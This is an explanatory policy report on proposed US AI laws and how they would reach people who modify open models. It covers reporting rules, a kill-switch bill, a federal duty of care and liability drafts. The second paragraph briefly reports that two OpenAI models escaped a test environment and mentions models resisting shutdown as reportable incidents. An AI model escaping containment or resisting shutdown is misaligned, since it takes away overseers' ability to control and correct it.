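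Thousands of these models are on a public website under their own names, which makes a reporting rule more practical than it would be on a black market. Representative Andy Ogles suggested otherwise after the April demonstration, when he said he was frightened by how readily available the software was "on kind of the black market right now".

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, deals with a different problem. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, reports that it would apply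 only to firms earning at least $500 million a year from the technology, and to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

The bill clearly would not cover a volunteer who spent $18 fine-tuning a model, but it might cover a large company that modified a very expensive one, depending on whether the original model's training counts. The bill would require reports within 15 days of incidents such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. This is a different requirement from publishing test results before release.

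Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a broader proposal, a September draft that would give AI firms a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its effect on people who modify models would depend on whether it treats them as AI firms. If it overrode California's law without replacing the disclosure that the state now requires, there would be less reporting than before.

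A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive comes closer to addressing open models. It would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security of the open-source ecosystem, and it would set up centres to test AI models' capabilities and weaknesses. These centres could test popular modified models, but the government would provide the evidence, not the modifier.

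In September, shortly before a House recess lasting through the midterm elections, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act quickly on AI oversight. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes them as saying the country can't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They were writing about large AI companies, but publishers of modified models also choose which results to show.

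Liability could affect modifiers even without a rule on reporting. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on an October draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. If a final law counted modifiers as developers, they would have a reason to test for dangerous changes before release, but also a reason to avoid testing, because a bad result could become evidence against them in court. A law could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as evidence of carelessness, though courts would then have to decide how much testing to expect from a volunteer.
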